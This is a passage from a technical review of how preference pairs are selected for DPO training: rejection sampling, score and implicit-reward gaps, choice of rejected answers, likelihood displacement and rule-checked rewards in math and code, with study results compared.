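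A simpler use of the same 64 samples came close to RSO. Liu and colleagues ran a knockout tournament in which the scorer picked the winner of each pair and the winners met again, producing 63 training pairs from 64 answers. Without any filter, the tournament method reached a 71.1% win rate on summaries according to the judge, against 71.9% for RSO with its four pairs per prompt. That difference is hardly larger than the half-point discrepancy between two figures in the paper for what appears to be the same setting (69.0% and 68.5%). The filter's main advantage here is that it needs far fewer training pairs. Adding a tournament to RSO raised the scorer's win rate from 92.4% to 93.4%, but the judge's fell from 71.9% to 71.7%.

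Liu and colleagues tested β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the summaries, and 0.5 did best. They argue that picking only the top answers relies too much on the reward model, whose errors the trained model may then exploit. This test can't confirm that, because the same reward model scored the results, so exploiting its errors should have raised the score. The lower score at β = 0 must have some other cause, possibly that the eight highest-scoring answers are too alike to teach the model much.

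### Does it matter where the pairs come from?

One objection to RSO's premise is that enough pairs from any source should lead DPO to π_opt. The Bradley-Terry formula applies to any two answers to the same prompt, whoever wrote them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the equation they fit does not depend on how the pairs were drawn.

This is true only if the pairs include the answers that matter, there are enough pairs, the model can represent the reward, and people's preferences fit the formula. Later theoretical work covers what happens when these conditions fail.

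Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO determines the relative probabilities only of answers that appear in the pairs. If the only pair prefers A to H, a model can give a third answer, C, almost any probability without changing the loss. Pan and colleagues likewise conclude that DPO cannot promote high-reward answers that are missing from the data, however low the loss falls. The result applies less strictly to real language models, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all answers. In one test by Kim and colleagues, a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one. With many pairs, such side effects can do harm, and many chosen answers became less likely.

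RSO draws all its samples from the SFT model, so it can change how often an answer appears in the pairs but cannot add answers that the model doesn't produce. Improving the chosen answer in each pair can also bring only a modest benefit. Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in a public dataset with the best of an eight-billion-parameter model's own samples. The model trained on the new pairs beat the one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with samples from the improved model, raised this to 58.6%.

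The source of the pairs also affects how many DPO needs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses this in a simplified model of DPO, using a coverage number C that is large when the sampling model rarely produces the kinds of answers that distinguish the target. If all pairs come from the initial model, DPO can need on the order of C/ε² pairs to reach an error of ε. If the model resamples after each round, it needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), where R limits how far the target can be from the initial model. For ε = 0.1 and R = 5, the multiplier on C falls from 100 to about 4, which matters because C can grow exponentially with R.

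The same analysis suggests that samples from π_opt may not be the best possible data. It describes a sampler that takes half its answers from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed to spread the comparisons evenly over the features of possible answers. This sampler needs only two rounds, and the number of pairs no longer depends on C. Computing the fixed distribution for every prompt would be impractical for a language model, but the result shows that well-spread comparisons can be more informative than comparisons between good answers alone.

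*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) studies how quickly DPO learns in an idealised setting with exact gradients. When pairs are drawn uniformly from all possible answers, the error after T steps is at most 0.588ᵀ. A mixed sampler draws some pairs uniformly and builds the others from one answer tilted towards high reward and one tilted towards low reward. With this sampler, the error is at most 0.5 raised to the power 2ᵀ − 1. After five steps, the two bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000000005.

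Shi and colleagues offer another explanation of why RSO works. They prove that the trained model's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most its average error in estimating the reward difference between an answer from π_opt and one of its own. Errors on answers that neither model would give hardly matter, so it makes sense to train on answers that a good model would write. But their result would favour pairing an answer from π_opt with one from the model being trained, whereas RSO takes both from its approximation of π_opt.

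Their experiments with language models give only limited support to the mixed sampler. After three rounds on a safety dataset, a practical version of it won 80.7% of comparisons against the reference model, compared with 78.3% for ordinary on-policy DPO and 73.3% for DPO with samples from the fixed reference model. On a second dataset, the mixed sampler led on-policy DPO by only 0.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. The reward model that labelled the training pairs was also used to compute the win rates.

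### When the model cannot fit every preference

Even unlimited data may not help if the model cannot represent the true reward. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then produces a compromise, weighted by how often each pair of answers appears in the data. A different mix of pairs can produce a different model, even if every label is sound.

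The example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. It can make the first answer more likely only by raising θ, which makes the second answer, the best one, less likely.

Suppose nearly all the data compare the first answer with the third. The first is the better of the two, so DPO increases θ. With β = 10 and only these comparisons, θ settles at 0.1, and the probabilities become about 37%, 30% and 33%. The second answer, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2.00 to 1.97. If all three comparisons are equally common, θ becomes negative and the best answer gains probability.

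A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible answers, so it cannot adjust the probability of each answer independently. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to account for the part of the reward that the model cannot represent. In their tests with language models, this method matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

People's preferences may also not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this failure by checking preferences among three answers at a time. If people prefer the first answer to the second 73% of the time, and the second to the third 73% of the time, the formula requires them to prefer the first to the third 88% of the time. If the actual figure is also 73%, the ranking is still consistent, but no set of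 scores reproduces all three percentages. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model does not remove this kind of error. DPO can again only approximate the preferences, so the mix of pairs can again affect the result.

This problem can arise in RSO. A reward model that scores each answer separately always satisfies the triangle condition, but RSO's scorer may not, because it compares two answers at a time. For example, it could rate answer A above answer B when it compares each with the baseline, but rate B above A when it labels the pair directly.

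### Accepting pairs by their score gap

Ada-RS, the method that Ge and colleagues used to train a shopping assistant, moves the random acceptance from single answers to pairs. Because the gap is a difference between two scores, the acceptance probability is proportional to a product of two factors:

exp(r⁺/β_rs) · exp(−r⁻/β_rs)

The first factor favours high-scoring chosen answers, much as RSO does. The second favours low-scoring rejected answers, which RSO tends to filter out. Accepted pairs therefore contrast high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, as do pairs from the tilted part of the mixed sampler that Shi and colleagues analysed.

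Ge and colleagues sampled six answers per prompt, three with written-out reasoning and three without, and varied β_rs. All the runs in the table include the extra loss term that raises the chosen answer's probability.

| β_rs | Pairs kept (%) | Correct tool calls (%) | Calls with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 84.1 | 50.6 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 86.3 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 89.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 89.7 | 17.0 |
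| close to 0 | 10 | 90.0 | 13.0 |

Stricter filtering helped, but randomness seems to have added little. With β_rs close to zero, the rule practically pairs the best answer with the worst. This setting gave the highest accuracy with 12,000 of the 120,000 available pairs, and training took about a tenth of the time. The test set had 2,510 tool calls, so the accuracies in the last three rows are too close to rank with confidence. The lowest rate of reasoning came at β_rs = 0.1, which is the only sign that some randomness might be useful.

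In RSO's own test, by contrast, β = 0 did worse than 0.5. At their strictest settings, RSO keeps only the top answers, which have similar scores, while Ada-RS keeps the pairs with the widest contrasts. This may explain the difference in results. The tasks also differ greatly. Ge and colleagues could check automatically whether a tool call was correct, while RSO relied on a learned model to score summaries and conversations.

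### Accepting only what several models agree on

Rejection sampling can also take place after training, when the finished system answers a user, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) do in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They observed that DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version of the model.

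PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the same base model on each, using a slightly more cautious form of the DPO loss. The resulting models form an ensemble. After a correction that puts the members on a common scale, the target distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, so an answer is likely only if every member assigns it a high probability.

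To sample from this distribution, the system draws an answer from one member and accepts it with probability

(lowest probability among the members) / (probability under the member that produced it)

Leaving the correction aside, if one model gives an answer a probability of 2% and another gives it 0.5%, the system accepts that answer a quarter of the time when the first model draws it. This follows the same logic as RSO, but uses the ensemble's disagreement instead of a reward model's score. The more the members disagree, the more draws the system needs. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "I do not know" after too many failed attempts.

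Full rejection sampling gave the best win rate in the comparison but was slow, so the larger experiments used an approximation that combines the members' probabilities token by token. On AlpacaEval 2, this version beat the starting model 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two earlier methods designed to prevent the same decline reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Two or three members were enough to prevent the decline in the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models. For two of these models, adding more members made the results worse because each member had less data.

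PEPO also has a theoretical guarantee. The amount of data it needs depends on how well the data cover the good policy it is compared with, whereas guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy the model could represent. But the proof assumes a finite list of prompts and answers, and the required data grow with the square of the number of possible answers. For free text, that number is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. PEPO also has to run several models to produce each answer and does not yield a single model that developers could train further.

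Barla and colleagues designed the ensemble to guard against errors from limited data, since members trained on different pairs are unlikely to make the same chance mistakes. It may not guard against a bias that runs through all the pairs. If one scorer labelled every pair and consistently gave longer answers higher scores, each member would probably learn to do the same, and their agreement would make the biased answers look safe.

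## Do more samples and wider score gaps make a better model?

Sampling more candidates raises the best score and lowers the worst. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of five candidates is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is 2.7 above it. The worst candidate falls below the mean by the same amounts. With best-against-worst selection, the chosen answers should therefore be better with 200 samples than with five, and the score gap should be more than twice as wide. In practice, models trained on these pairs are often no better, and some are worse.

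### Where best-against-worst goes wrong

*Finding the Sweet Spot* provides the clearest evidence. The researchers sampled different numbers of answers per prompt from four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts with rated answers. They scored the samples with a reward model, then trained each model with DPO on its own best and worst answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other three models' win rates fluctuated or eventually declined.

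The researchers then looked for better pairs among 200 samples. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations (SD) on either side of it. Seven answers form 21 possible pairs, so training each of the four models on each pairing produced 84 models. In most cases, the best pairing was an answer 2 SD above the mean with one 2 SD below it. With this pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18%, about three points more than when it was trained on the best and worst of five samples. Pairing 2 SD above with 1 SD above gave only 34.63%, still higher than the model's 23.75% before training.

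A smaller experiment with 400 samples per prompt shows how much the choice of rejected answer matters. The figures are length-controlled win rates (%) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3 | 35.2 |
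| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4 | – |

The researchers stress the position 2 SD below the mean, but a wide range of positions works well. When the chosen answer has the highest score, rejecting an average answer instead lowers the win rate by less than a point. The standard error of an AlpacaEval win rate can be as large as 1.8 points, so the three middle rows of that column are too close to rank. The only clearly bad choices are rejecting the very worst answer and rejecting one nearly as good as the chosen answer.

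The researchers attribute the damage from the very worst answers to overfitting, because best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They also argue mathematically that very wide score gaps saturate the loss and leave little to learn. This argument is suggestive at best, because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the model's own log-probabilities. Another possible reason is that the model writes something as bad as the worst of 200 answers only about once in 200 attempts, and such an answer may well be broken in an obvious way, like answer H in the sky example. A model can learn to tell that answer from a good one without learning what separates a good answer from an ordinary one.

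### How many samples are worth paying for?

Changing how the rejected answer is picked makes extra samples useful again. The researchers still used the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen answer, but they used the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a substitute for the answer 2 SD below the mean. On a bell curve it is closer to 1 SD below, but the table suggests the difference hardly matters. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

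The gains are small for 80 times as many samples. Using 400 samples, with the one 2 SD below the mean as the rejected answer, gave 49.1%. The best published comparison in the paper, an earlier DPO result by other researchers, reached 48.2% with the same model and five samples. The gain over the paper's own five-sample run is about four points.

At the low end, the number of samples matters even less. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds of DPO. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, GPT-4o rated them together with an answer of its own, and pairs with a wide enough rating gap were used for training. Varying the number of samples from one to seven changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.1 points, and varying the minimum gap from 1 to 5 changed it by at most 2.4. Leaving out GPT-4o's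 answers, dropping the pairs saved from earlier rounds, or keeping only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. These are single runs, and GPT-4o was also the final judge, which may have favoured models trained on its answers.

Developers could also vary the number of samples by prompt. In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) update an estimate of the score distribution after each answer and stop when the expected improvement from another is too small to justify generating it. With Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, this reduced the average number of samples from 32 to 7.8, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 36.0% to 33.5%. They also propose using the method to build preference data, but these figures are for choosing an answer to show the user, without any training.

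### Two kinds of gap

Advice on gaps conflicts partly because researchers measure two different things. The score gap, which is explicit, is the difference between the scores a scorer gives the two answers. The implicit reward gap is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. It is large when training has moved the model strongly towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. A pair can have a wide score gap and a small implicit gap when the scorer rates the answers very differently but the model has not yet learned the difference.

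In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The wider the gap, the better the result. But discarding the close pairs would be wasteful, since about half of the dataset's pairs differ by less than one rating point. The chosen answer in a close pair can still be a good example, even if the pair may be a poor guide to which answer is better. Pang and colleagues used DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the other 7,387 pairs. This did better than DPO on all the pairs.

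Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on pairs with small implicit reward gaps. They ranked the pairs in four public datasets by implicit gap and trained on the smallest 10%. On AlpacaEval 2, this selection scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than a random 10% on every dataset, and it matched or beat training on all the data. They justify the rule with DPO's gradient, which multiplies each pair's contribution by σ(−implicit gap). This factor is 0.5 when the gap is zero and 0.05 when it is 3, so pairs with small gaps have more influence on each update.

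One weakness of this justification is that every pair starts training with an implicit gap of zero and the same factor of 0.5, because the model and its reference are identical. Qi and colleagues computed the gaps with a different model that had already been through DPO, so their rule relies on pairs that remained hard for one model also being hard for another. The rule also puts pairs with negative gaps first. In these pairs, the selecting model ranks the responses in the opposite order to the label. Some of them will be valuable corrections and others will be labelling errors.

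In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence, meaning how much a training step on that pair would also reduce the loss on held-out pairs. They then continued training separately on the lowest, middle and highest thirds by influence. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The lowest third raised the held-out loss, while the highest third reduced it at first, but then the model overfitted and the loss rose again. Influence rose with the implicit gap, so pairs with the smallest gaps tended to be the least useful, contrary to the rule from Qi and colleagues.

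Computing influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a one-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two quick measures, one of them the model's own implicit gap after a short warm-up, and kept the pairs in the middle range of both. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the 64% of pairs that passed gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 87.1% against the SFT model, compared with 78.4% for training on all the pairs. RS-DPO, which samples new answers instead of filtering existing ones, reached 84.8%. With Qwen3-8B-Base, RS-DPO did better than the filter, at 74.1% against 71.5%. The selected pairs also differed from model to model, which is a reason to be careful with gaps computed by a different model.

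The two kinds of gap can also work together. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a rule that picks the pair with the largest value of

score gap × σ(−implicit gap)

The rule gives higher values to pairs with a clear score difference that the model has not yet learned. A pair with a score gap of 2 and an implicit gap of 0 gets a value of 1.0, while a pair with a score gap of 3 and an implicit gap of 2 gets only 0.36 because the model has largely learned that preference already.

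### Does the chosen or the rejected answer matter more?

A wider score gap often comes with a better chosen answer, so a benefit attributed to the gap may come from the better answer instead. Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately using UltraFeedback pairs. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by substituting worse rejected answers, with the chosen answers unchanged, raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

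They explain this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ [π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities of drawing y as the chosen and as the rejected answer, and the formula assumes the two draws are independent. If an answer almost never appears as chosen, the ratio is close to zero, and making the answer more common among the rejected ones changes little. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w, so the trained model can only reproduce the chosen answers. With the usual β of about 0.1, however, an answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected answers becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely relative to one that is equally common in both. The mix of rejected answers can therefore matter a good deal.

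Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, show that wrong answers from a smaller model can work better as rejected answers than the trained model's own. They trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics problems. In every comparison, the chosen answers were the same correct ones from a stronger model, and every rejected answer was wrong. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of the programming problems when the rejected answers came from its own original model. Using wrong answers from a one-billion-parameter model raised this to 63.3% and took a fraction of the compute for sampling.

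This seems to contradict the earlier finding that a model's own samples make the best pairs. Cai and colleagues suggest that a strong model's wrong answers are often near misses, which share most of their content with the correct answer and leave DPO little to contrast. To test this, they had one small model write eight wrong answers per problem and compared ways of picking one, holding length and the share of passed tests nearly constant. Picking answers to which the reference model assigned low probability gave 63.1%, against 61.9% for high-probability ones. But low probability is not enough. For the three largest models, replacing the rejected answers with gibberish did about as well as fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, which fits the idea that models learn little from obviously broken answers.

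The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Changing only the rejected answers moved the win rate by up to 2.9 points in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments and the solve rate by 3.6 points in Cai and colleagues' study. Pan and colleagues call the effect limited because they compare it with the larger effect of improving the chosen answers. Cai and colleagues could not make that comparison because their chosen answers were all correct and stayed the same.

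*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the rejected answer a dominant role in a different sense, by showing that driving its probability to zero is enough to minimise the DPO loss. The paper's alternative loss limits this effect by replacing the trained model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. This result concerns how the loss falls during training and is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that better chosen answers produce better models.

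### Can careful selection beat random pairs?

Active selection tries to pick the pairs that will teach the model most before they are labelled. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random selection in online DPO, where the current model keeps generating new answers. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest implicit gap. Under both methods, a reward model or a language model labelled the pairs.

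Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because a modern model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough. They tested only one active method, on models with up to seven billion parameters. That method selected pairs with wide implicit gaps, so the result provides little evidence about rules that select pairs with small ones.

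The experiments also showed that a model can have a high win rate even though its accuracy has fallen. When a small, weak model acted as judge, some trained models won more than 90% of comparisons against their SFT model but lost over ten points of accuracy on general benchmarks. Active selection reduced this loss for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. With random pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The differences between random and active selection were much smaller for the larger Llama-3.2-3B and the newer Qwen3-1.7B.

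### Which advice applies when?

The studies differ in where the answers came from, how the researchers measured the gap and what they tested:

| Study | Answers | Measure | Test | Best pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | the model's own | reward model's score | chat | wide gap, without the worst answer |
| Pang and colleagues | fixed dataset | language model's rating | chat | wide gap |
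| Qi and colleagues | fixed datasets | another model's implicit gap | chat | small gap |
| Zhang and colleagues | fixed dataset | the trained model's implicit gap and loss | chat | middle range |
| Pan and colleagues | mostly from other models | reward model's score | chat, knowledge, mathematics | best chosen answer |
| Cai and colleagues | chosen from a stronger model | reference model's likelihood | programming, mathematics | rejected answer unlikely but realistic |

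The safest rule for a developer who samples from the model being trained is to choose the best answer and reject an ordinary or fairly poor one. Five to 20 samples per prompt capture most of the benefit. More samples are worthwhile only if sampling takes little compute and the rejected answer does not become more extreme as the number grows. The rule also depends on the scorer's accuracy, because a scoring error is more likely to put an answer first among 200 samples than among five.

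With a fixed dataset, pairs with nearly equal scores are better suited to fine-tuning than to DPO, because their labels are the least reliable. Selecting pairs by implicit reward gap makes sense when the labels are good, and the developer should compute the gap with the model being trained. If the labels are noisy, pairs with mid-sized gaps are safer than those with the smallest gaps, where labelling errors are most common.

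If a stronger model can supply the chosen answers, improving them should come first. Once they are all correct, as in programming with reliable tests, only the rejected answers can still be improved, and a smaller model may be the best source of those. In online training, random pairs are a sensible default for models that train stably. Active selection is worth the extra effort mainly when repeated runs show that a model is prone to collapse. Developers can detect collapse only if they measure general ability as well as win rates.

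## How does the method work when a program checks the answers?

Many mathematics problems have a known answer, and developers can run code against tests. For these tasks, a short program can replace the reward model and score each candidate 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The selection rule then pairs right answers with wrong ones.

### Right solutions against wrong ones

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat in this way on about 7,500 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. In their method, Iterative RPO, the model first writes 30 solutions to each problem, each ending in a clearly marked final answer. A program compares that answer with the known one and sorts the solutions into a right list and a wrong list. It then pairs right solutions with wrong ones in list order,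 returning to the top of a list that runs out, until it has 10 pairs. The researchers added the human-written solution to the right list so that it was never empty. One round gave between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs.

The loss adds a second term to DPO:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y⁺ | x) / (number of tokens in y⁺)

The extra term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the right solution, averaged over its tokens and given a weight of α = 1. After training, the new model writes 30 new solutions to every problem and serves as the reference model for the next round. In the third and fourth rounds, the researchers made the sampling more random, hoping to get enough wrong solutions from the improved model.

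They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, which contains competition problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on right solutions only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
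| Iterative RPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Iterative RPO, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Iterative RPO, round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

The scores are dated, and GPT-4 had already reached 92.0% on GSM8K at the time, but the comparisons between rows are still useful. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while a second round with fresh solutions gave 78.0%, so new samples helped more than extra pairs from the old model. The wrong solutions mattered too. When the researchers fine-tuned only on right solutions, wrong ones became more likely at almost the same rate, presumably because solutions to the same problem share much of their text.

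Part of the improvement came from making the model more consistent. Before the first round of training, taking the most common answer among 32 samples already gave 70.7% on GSM8K, close to the model's single-answer accuracy after that round. Later rounds raised single-answer accuracy further, to 81.6% after the fourth, and voting increased that to 88.7%.

### Why the right answer can become less likely

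Plain DPO, trained on the same pairs as the first round of Iterative RPO, scored 11 points lower on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions before DPO did not close the gap, scoring 60.3%, so the added term had to be part of the loss.

DPO constrains only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the right solution by 5 and that of the wrong one by 25. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward gap grows from 0 to 2 and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the right solution is about 150 times less likely than before. In the GSM8K runs, right solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely once the researchers added the extra term.

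In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement and show that it can occur with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a statement, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

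The paper's explanation starts from how a model picks the next word. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and scores each word by multiplying this list with the word's own list. Training on the pair moves the hidden state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Their shared negative meaning mostly cancels, and what remains may fit a different word better. In an invented example with one number for negation and one for shortness, "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). The direction is then (−0.2, 1), and a step along it adds 0.8 to the score of "No" and 1.2 to the score of "Yes".

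Longer answers behave similarly. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over each answer and measure how much the two sums overlap, relative to the size of the chosen answer's sum. On two public preference datasets, the pairs with the highest values reduced the probability of the chosen answers the most. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

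The likelihood term counteracts this by raising the right solution's log-probability independently of the wrong one's. DPO's gradient pushes the right solution's log-probability up and the wrong one's down with equal strength, 0.05 each at the start of training if β = 0.1. For a 100-token solution, the likelihood term adds only 0.01 to the upward push. But DPO's push weakens as the implicit gap between the two solutions grows, and the likelihood term becomes the stronger upward push once that gap passes 2.2.

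### Do newer models need the extra term?

In the DPO-R1 project, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied iterative DPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba built for mathematics. The newly released reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had been trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, and they wanted to see how simpler algorithms would do with the same kind of reward. In each round, the current model answered problems from two public collections, a rule-based reward scored the answers, and the selection rule paired a highest-scoring answer with a lowest-scoring one.

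The model card, RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, and the project's code page give average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2 (model card) or 33.9 (code page) |
| Fine-tuning on the best samples (RAFT) | 44.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.4 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 46.2 |
| DPO | 47.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 51.8 |
| PPO | 51.8 |

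PPO's 4.8-point lead over DPO from the same starting model overstates its advantage, because about two-thirds of the lead comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. The PPO model solved 13 of them and the DPO model solved eight. On the other four benchmarks, PPO led by an average of 1.9 points. PPO probably still has some advantage, because in a second comparison, which used training problems from MATH alone, it won on all five benchmarks and averaged 50.5% against DPO's 44.1%.

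DPO matched PPO only when it started from a supervised fine-tuned model, which already scored 44.4%. The project lists no PPO run from that model, so the result shows that fine-tuning followed by DPO can match PPO, but not that the two algorithms are equally good.

RLHFlow concludes that iterative DPO does not benefit from the likelihood term. The 0.8-point difference is too small to show that the term does harm, but the term produced nothing like the 11-point gain seen on GSM8K. Several differences between the projects could explain this. Iterative RPO took up to ten pairs from each problem and tested the term in a single round, whereas DPO-R1 took its pairs from the extremes and kept refreshing them. Qwen2.5-Math had also been trained on far more mathematics than Llama 2. Neither project varied these factors separately. Ge and colleagues' shopping assistant did need a term of this kind,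 so it makes sense to track the log-probability of the chosen answers during training and add the term if it falls.

### Selecting pairs when every score is 0 or 1

With a binary reward, two answers' scores can differ only by 0 or 1, so a threshold can't separate large gaps from small ones. Under the RS-DPO rule with τ = 1, a gap of 1 gives σ(1) = 0.73. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore discard every pair, and a threshold of 0.70 would keep every pair of a right and a wrong answer. The best-against-worst rule would pair any right answer with any wrong one.

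A binary reward has no extreme scores, so sampling more candidates mainly improves the chance of getting both right and wrong answers, which are needed to form a pair. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, five samples include a right solution in 41% of cases, and 30 samples do in 96%.

The method needs a rule other than the score for pairing right answers with wrong ones. Iterative RPO pairs them in list order, which is effectively random. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) paired each right solution with the wrong one at the greatest edit distance from it, because earlier work had attributed likelihood displacement to similar pairs. Later work found that edit distance does not predict displacement, which weakens the case for this rule.

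Ties do more harm when a developer turns them into preference pairs. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers per unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a general reward model picked the winner. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results.

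The refusal rate fell because of tied pairs, in which both responses had the same score. It fell when training used only pairs of two refusals, and also when it used only pairs of two non-refusals. Adding a likelihood term prevented the drop, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar hidden states raised refusal rates further. This filter stopped working when it kept more than 15% of the pairs. For a developer with a binary reward, the simplest precaution is to drop tied pairs, as Iterative RPO does.

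### Pairs from unit tests

In programming, the checker runs each candidate against unit tests, which give the program fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three code models write eight programs per problem. Each model filled in the bodies of functions whose names and descriptions came from a reference solution. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests in the dataset, and DPO trained on pairs of one passing and one failing program.

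The gains from DPO were small. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of 148 practical programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct improved from 10.1% to 11.5%, or two more tasks solved. Of the other two models, one solved one more task and the other did not improve. All three had already been trained extensively on code, and they had little room to improve on easier benchmarks.

Nechnech and colleagues had a language model write a second set of tests for the individual functions, and used these to choose among programs that had the same overall result. Among passing programs, they favoured those in which every function passed its own tests. Among failing programs, they favoured those with a mix of correct and faulty functions, because these show where the fault lies. This suits the function-level method they were developing, but it may suit plain DPO less well because it favours near misses,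 which Cai and colleagues suspected give DPO too little to contrast.

A checker can also count the tests that a program passes, so the gap between two scores can again vary in size. If the program that passes more tests is preferred, two failing programs can form a pair, but training then moves the model towards a program that does not work.

### Right answers with wrong steps

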